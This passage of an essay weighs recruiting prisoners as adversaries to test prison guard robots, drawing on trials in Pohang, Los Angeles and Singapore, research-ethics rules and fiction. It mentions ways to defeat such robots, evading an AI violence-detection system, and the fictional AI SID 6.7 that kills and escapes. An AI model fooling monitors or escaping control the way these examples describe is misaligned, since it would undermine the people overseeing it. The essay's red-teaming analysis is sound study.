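As described, the arena would not include a live adversary either. Tsai and colleagues deliberately exclude physical attacks from their definition of safety, and the hazards would come from a search completed before the robot arrived. Organisers could change this cheaply by giving a person in another room the remote control for the padded obstacle. She could wait to move it until the robot's hands were full, use it to block the door the robot was heading for, or have it follow close behind the robot, all while staying out of the robot's reach.

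## Prisoners as adversaries in tests, in fact and in fiction

The strongest argument for recruiting prisoners as test adversaries is that a robot guarding a prison will meet people who badly want to get past it, have years to work out how, and know the building better than its designers do. The woman steering a padded obstacle around an imitation kitchen has neither that motive nor that much time. However, prisoners depend on their jailers for almost everything, so a prison can't easily tell whether they have agreed freely.

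### What a prisoner knows that an actor doesn't

A prisoner may know things that an actor playing an inmate is unlikely to learn from a briefing and an afternoon, such as which camera fogs up in winter, which officer ignores alarms near the end of a shift, and what he can make out of a bed frame. He can also watch a machine for months before he tries anything. The Marines who beat DARPA's sensor had nothing to gain except winning the game, and they needed only a day.

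There is a little evidence that real prisoners defeat machines that do well in demonstrations. In 2011, a columnist for the Law Gazette, a British legal magazine, recalled watching a demonstration of an American robot guard some 20 years earlier. The prison sent the robot into action only once, to film a riot, and lost it. This is one person's old anecdote, but it is plausible, because a demonstration for visitors would not include a full riot.

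Prisoners also have a stake in the result. If a guard robot mistakes an epileptic seizure for a fight, an inmate will suffer, and a test that uses only healthy actors may never reveal the mistake.

A weakness of this argument is that a prisoner who finds a way past the robot has good reason to keep it secret, just as a criminal with a valuable attack on a language model has reason to stay out of contests. The flaw may be worth more to him than anything the testers can offer, and other inmates may punish him for reporting it. The most capable prisoners could therefore deliberately let the robot pass its tests.

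A prison that recruits an inmate to attack a robot can explain the risks and let him stop whenever he likes. If he agrees freely, he is a participant. A prison can also switch the robot on in the corridor outside his cell without recruiting him. He is then a bystander, but unlike a shopper who meets a robot in Osaka, he can't take another route. If he kicks the robot, he becomes an adversary nobody recruited, and the prison may punish him. The known trials all seem to be of this second kind, with inmates living around the machine or having it used on them.

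### Patrol robots in Pohang

In November 2011, South Korean researchers announced that they would try out three robot guards in a prison in the city of Pohang. The Asian Forum for Corrections, a group that studies crime and prisons, led the project with the justice ministry's cooperation. According to NDTV, it had a budget of one billion won, or about $850,000. (Digital Trends' *Meet South Korea's new robotic prison guards* gives a similar figure as the price of each robot, but most reports give it for the whole project.)

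Each robot stood 1.5 metres high and moved on four wheels, guided by tags on the corridor ceilings. It had a microphone, a speaker and cameras, including one that measured depth. Its software scanned for behaviour that might indicate a suicide attempt, an assault or arson, and alerted the officers on duty. They could talk to a prisoner through the robot or steer it with an iPad.

The robots had no means of touching inmates, some of whom had worried about rough handling. Lee Baik-chul, the professor who led the project, called the machines "helpers" and said their job was not to crack down on violent prisoners, according to The Week's *South Korea's 'humane and friendly' robotic prison guards*. In a jailbreak, robots of this design could do little more than raise the alarm, although Correctional News' *Robots Serve as Wardens in South Korea* claimed that they could stop one. The developers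 hoped that a later version would search inmates' bodies.

The trial was due to last a month from March 2012, and it was under way by April, when Popular Science's *Mood-Sensing Robot Prison Guard Begins First Real-World Test in Korea* (2012) linked to a video of a robot with a prisoner. Yirka (2012), in *Robot guards being tested in South Korea*, argued that fixed cameras connected to a computer could do most of the same work, which is a good point. He also suspected the government of using prisoners to develop its robot industry because they couldn't object. He was only guessing at the government's motives, though he was clearly right that the inmates couldn't object.

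Neither the forum nor the government appears to have published any results. Even a full report would have given little evidence of how well the robots could detect trouble. If one serious incident a week occurred in the corridors they patrolled, a month would include about four. A robot that detected all four might still miss up to 53 per cent of such incidents, at 95 per cent confidence.

The researchers would have learned even less about sabotage from the trial. The Los Angeles Times' *South Korean robot prison guards* (2011) quoted an internet commentator who asked, "What if someone just poured water over its head?" The researchers would have found out only if an inmate happened to try it.

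South Korea's prison service wants to use AI to look for early signs of violence and self-harm in its inmate records. Its head, Lee Hong-yeon, said in The Korea Times' *Inside Korea's plan for AI-aided prisons* (2026) that staff would first check that false alerts stay below an acceptable limit and compare error rates between groups of prisoners. These checks matter for fairness, but neither involves an adversary. For example, if the system flags repeated hostile remarks to officers, an inmate who works this out can avoid making them while planning an attack.

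### The heat beam at Pitchess

In August 2010, Lee Baca, the sheriff of Los Angeles County, announced plans to install an "Assault Intervention Device" in a dormitory at the Pitchess Detention Center. The device, made by Raytheon, fires an invisible beam that heats the skin until the person jumps out of the way. The case is relevant because the sheriff proposed to try a new machine on people who could not leave the building. It has no bearing on how robust AI is, since the device was a weapon controlled by an operator and not an AI system.

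Baca argued that deputies could stop a fight quickly without entering the room or injuring anyone. The Associated Press reported that the jail's version was far less powerful than the military one and limited each beam to three seconds. Commander Bob Osborne, who oversaw the department's technology, said the device would be more humane than batons or tear gas. He had stood in the beam more than 50 times without lasting damage.

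Osborne's experience is some evidence that a brief exposure is usually safe. If his exposures were independent, 50 without injury would mean, with 95 per cent confidence, that the risk of injury from each was below about 6 per cent. But they all involved one man who had chosen to stand there and could presumably step aside, whereas an inmate might be ill, asleep or trapped behind other people.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), whose lawyers represented the county's nearly 20,000 prisoners and detainees, called the plan "tantamount to torture". In its letter to Baca, the ACLU (2010) pointed out that a military version with the wrong power setting had burned five airmen during Air Force tests, one of whom had to be flown to a burns unit. It also cited the physicist Jürgen Altmann, who had warned that repeated firing at the same person could cause permanent injury or death. A three-second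 limit on each beam doesn't remove that danger if the operator can fire again at once.

The ACLU also distrusted the operators. As the jails' court-appointed monitor, it had documented a long history of violence by deputies against inmates. Baca had not consulted it about the device. The ACLU added in its press release that not everybody in a county jail has been convicted of a crime, as the sheriff knew (ACLU).

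Baca's comparison with batons is fair when a deputy would otherwise have used one. But a weapon that works from a safe distance and leaves no mark is tempting to use more often, and an inmate would find it harder to prove its misuse. A trial would therefore have to count firings as well as injuries.

The sheriff's department hoped to have the device in place by early September 2010. The following April, Brodheim's *Heat Ray Device, Rejected by Military, to be Tested* still described the test as upcoming. Nobody appears to have published results from the device's use on inmates.

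### A robot with pepper spray

The Singapore Prison Service (2026) is trying out a machine called PROTECT that both patrols and uses force. It can follow a set route by itself, steer around obstacles and warn officers if somebody tampers with it. An officer in the control room can give orders through it and, if inmates disobey, set off a loud acoustic device, a light or an irritant spray.

The service planned to run one robot in each of three prisons from October 2026 to January 2027, according to Berita Harian's *Tiga robot mula buat rondaan di penjara dari Okt dalam fasa percubaan* (2026). The Straits Times' *Robots to be deployed to stop fights in Singapore prisons* reported that PROTECT can't yet recognise a fight or decide to act on one. Its AI recognises people and helps it steer.

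At a demonstration in September, two officers played inmates in a fight. The 510-kilogram robot, under remote control, drove through a plastic chair and sprayed them with water. ISO's contact limits for factories would allow a rigid machine of that weight to hit someone's chest at no more than about 0.3 metres per second, much slower than walking pace.

The pretend inmates wanted the demonstration to go well, but real ones may not. The spray reaches five metres, so two prisoners could stage a fight beside a rival and let the officer spray all three. Inmates might also learn to draw the robot to one end of the yard before something happens at the other. The trial may reveal such tricks, but the first person harmed by them would be a prisoner or an officer who was not trying to test anything.

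Russia's prison service has tried patrol robots at two institutions in the Samara region. According to Kommersant's *ФСИН запустила роботов-патрульных в Самарской области*, the service said that staff had assessed the robots' reliability and how well they worked with existing security systems, but gave no figures.

### What the research rules allow

Until the 1970s, American drug companies and universities ran many of their early trials in prisons. A national commission on research ethics then wrote the *Belmont Report* (1979), which is still the basis of the American rules. Its three principles are respect for persons, beneficence (limiting harm and increasing benefit) and justice.

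Respect for persons gives reasons both to let prisoners volunteer and to bar them. Barring them denies them a choice that other adults have, but admitting them may take advantage of pressures that would make them agree to almost anything. The commission called this a dilemma and did not claim to have solved it.

Under the principle of justice, researchers may study prisoners because the problem concerns prisoners, but should not choose them because they are easy to find and control. A test of a prison's own guard robot could meet this standard, but a test of a warehouse robot that used inmates because they were cheap would not.

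The detailed American rules are in Subpart C of the health department's research regulations, which also protect people awaiting trial. An ethics board that includes a prisoner or a prisoners' representative must approve the study. The risks must be ones that free volunteers would accept. Parole boards must not consider participation, and researchers must tell prisoners this beforehand.

The study must also fit a permitted category. Apart from some low-risk studies of disease, which the department allowed in 2003, there are four:

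| Permitted research | Main condition | Would a contest against a guard robot fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Causes and effects of crime and imprisonment | Minimal risk and no more than inconvenience | Only if the real subject was the prisoners' behaviour |
| Prisons as institutions, or prisoners as a group | Minimal risk and no more than inconvenience | Perhaps, if the robot was harmless |
| Conditions that particularly affect prisoners, such as hepatitis or addiction | The health secretary consults experts and publishes a notice | Perhaps, as part of a study of prison violence |
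| Practices likely to improve the subject's health or well-being | Further review if a control group may not benefit | Hardly, since the attacker gains nothing from being chased |

A patrol robot that detects suicide attempts would fit the last category better than a contest would, because it might benefit the inmates it monitors.

Many product trials fall outside these rules. Subpart C applies to research that the health department conducts or pays for, and to other federal agencies only if they have adopted it. The regulations also define research as a systematic investigation meant to produce generalizable knowledge, so a sheriff who tries out a device to decide whether his own jail should keep it can say he is only evaluating equipment. The inmates' extra protection therefore depends on who is paying for the trial and why, even though the beam is the same. Constitutional limits on their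 treatment still apply, but a court usually considers those after somebody has complained.

Prisons could voluntarily hold such trials to research standards. For *A Randomized Controlled Trial of the Impact of Body-Worn Cameras*, Cunningham, Lawrence and colleagues (2023) ran their study in a Virginia jail with Department of Justice funding and published a full report. Testing a patrol robot instead of cameras would not have prevented a similar report from Pohang.

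### Would consent, pay or a safer machine be enough?

Suppose a prison wants to recruit inmates to try to defeat a guard robot in a test. The *Belmont Report* distinguishes *coercion*, a threat of harm to make someone comply, from *undue influence*, an offer so generous that it distorts their judgement. The prison could do either unintentionally.

A signed consent form does little to prevent coercion, which depends on how prisoners expect to be treated if they refuse. If officers will know who refused, a prisoner may fear being given a worse job or cell even though nobody has threatened him. An outside team could recruit in private and keep the names from staff, but everyone will still see who walks out to the test yard. Individual consent isn't enough when a robot patrols a wing, because it will also pass the cells of prisoners who refused. The prison would need to offer them an equally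 comfortable wing without the robot.

Pay creates a different problem. Inmates in ordinary federal prison jobs earn roughly 12 to 40 cents an hour. If a company offered $15 an hour, it would pay more for each hour than the best-paid of them earn in 37, and many would accept risks they would otherwise refuse. If it offered 40 cents, it would get skilled security work for almost nothing. The federal prison system avoids the problem by banning incentives for its inmates in research, apart from soft drinks and snacks at the test. It might be fairer to pay the outside rate into an account that the prisoner can use after release, although the money would still tempt a man with a family to support.

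Using a safer robot helps most. If it weighs five kilograms and can only sound an alarm, a prisoner who felt pushed into the test loses only an afternoon. But even with a safe robot, if he proves good at getting past guards, the prison may decide that he is likely to escape and move him somewhere stricter. He would need a promise, preferably one a court would enforce, that nobody will use his performance against him.

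A low-risk contest could be acceptable with all of these protections, but they also remove much of the reason for holding it in a prison. The testers wanted adversaries with strong motives, and the rules rightly forbid them to offer earlier release, the reward that would motivate a prisoner most. Without a large reward, a prisoner who finds a serious flaw has good reason to keep it secret. Prisoners would still bring their knowledge of prisons, but the testers could get that from former prisoners too.

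### Convicts as test subjects in fiction

In the film *Virtuosity* (1995), two convicts test a virtual-reality simulator for training police. Their opponent is SID 6.7, a program that combines the personalities of many serial killers. SID kills one of the convicts through the simulator and later escapes into the real world in an artificial body. The authorities then offer the other convict, a former policeman, his freedom if he catches SID.

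The film is a poor model of the guard-robot test because the developers use convicts as substitutes for police officers, in a test that turns out to be lethal, and don't need anything that convicts know. Lewis's study of possible futures, written for a Californian police training programme, has a setting closer to that of the guard-robot test. It opens with a humanoid robot, Sentinel-7, finding hidden escape equipment while patrolling a fictional prison. But Sentinel-7 is already on routine duty, and nobody is testing it.

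George Saunders' short story *Escape from Spiderhead* (2010) deals much more directly with consent, though it has no robots. Its convicts live in a research centre, where they test drugs that alter feelings and speech. The narrator must say "Acknowledge" before the staff give him a dose. When he refuses to cooperate with one experiment, the staff seek permission to use a drug that makes people obedient.

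Danger and the lack of free consent are separate problems in these stories. If the simulator in *Virtuosity* could cause nothing worse than a headache, using convicts would seem a minor unfairness. If free, well-informed volunteers faced the lethal version, the test would still be reckless, but the developers would not be exploiting people in custody. In Saunders' story, making the drugs safe and pleasant would not make the narrator's consent real, because the staff would still decide what happened to him if he refused.

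The argument against using prisoners therefore assumes that the people running the test, or their allies, control what happens to a prisoner who refuses. How much harm can follow depends on how dangerous the machine is, not on whether it is intelligent or whether the prisoner is guilty, as Saunders' narrator is. In real prisons, outside recruiters and independent boards can weaken that control, but the prison still controls the prisoner's confinement. The stories can't show how often such a test would go wrong, because their plots needed a disaster.

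### People who play inmates

Role-players avoid most of this because they are free to leave. At the Mock Prison Riot, held at a former state penitentiary in Moundsville, West Virginia, volunteers play rioting inmates while prison tactical teams practise against them. Manufacturers bring new equipment, which the teams can try in the old prison's cell blocks and yards.

However, the volunteers work within scenarios and, like the opposing force at Fort Irwin, usually have to let the training continue. They also haven't spent three years studying one corridor, as a real prisoner might have. Singapore's demonstration was an even weaker test because the people playing inmates worked for the service that had helped develop the robot. An officer playing a prisoner may also think like an officer, the mirror-image mistake that the Defense Science Board found in red teams.

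A prison could run a much more realistic test by hiring former prisoners whose sentences and parole have both ended, so that no official has power over them. It could give them several weeks in a disused wing, with the robot running its ordinary patrol, and pay them for each different weakness they find. They would probably think of a simple attack, such as the bucket of water, on the first day. Their knowledge of prison may be a few years old, and money is a weaker motive than escape. But unlike serving prisoners, they would gain more by revealing a flaw than by hiding it.
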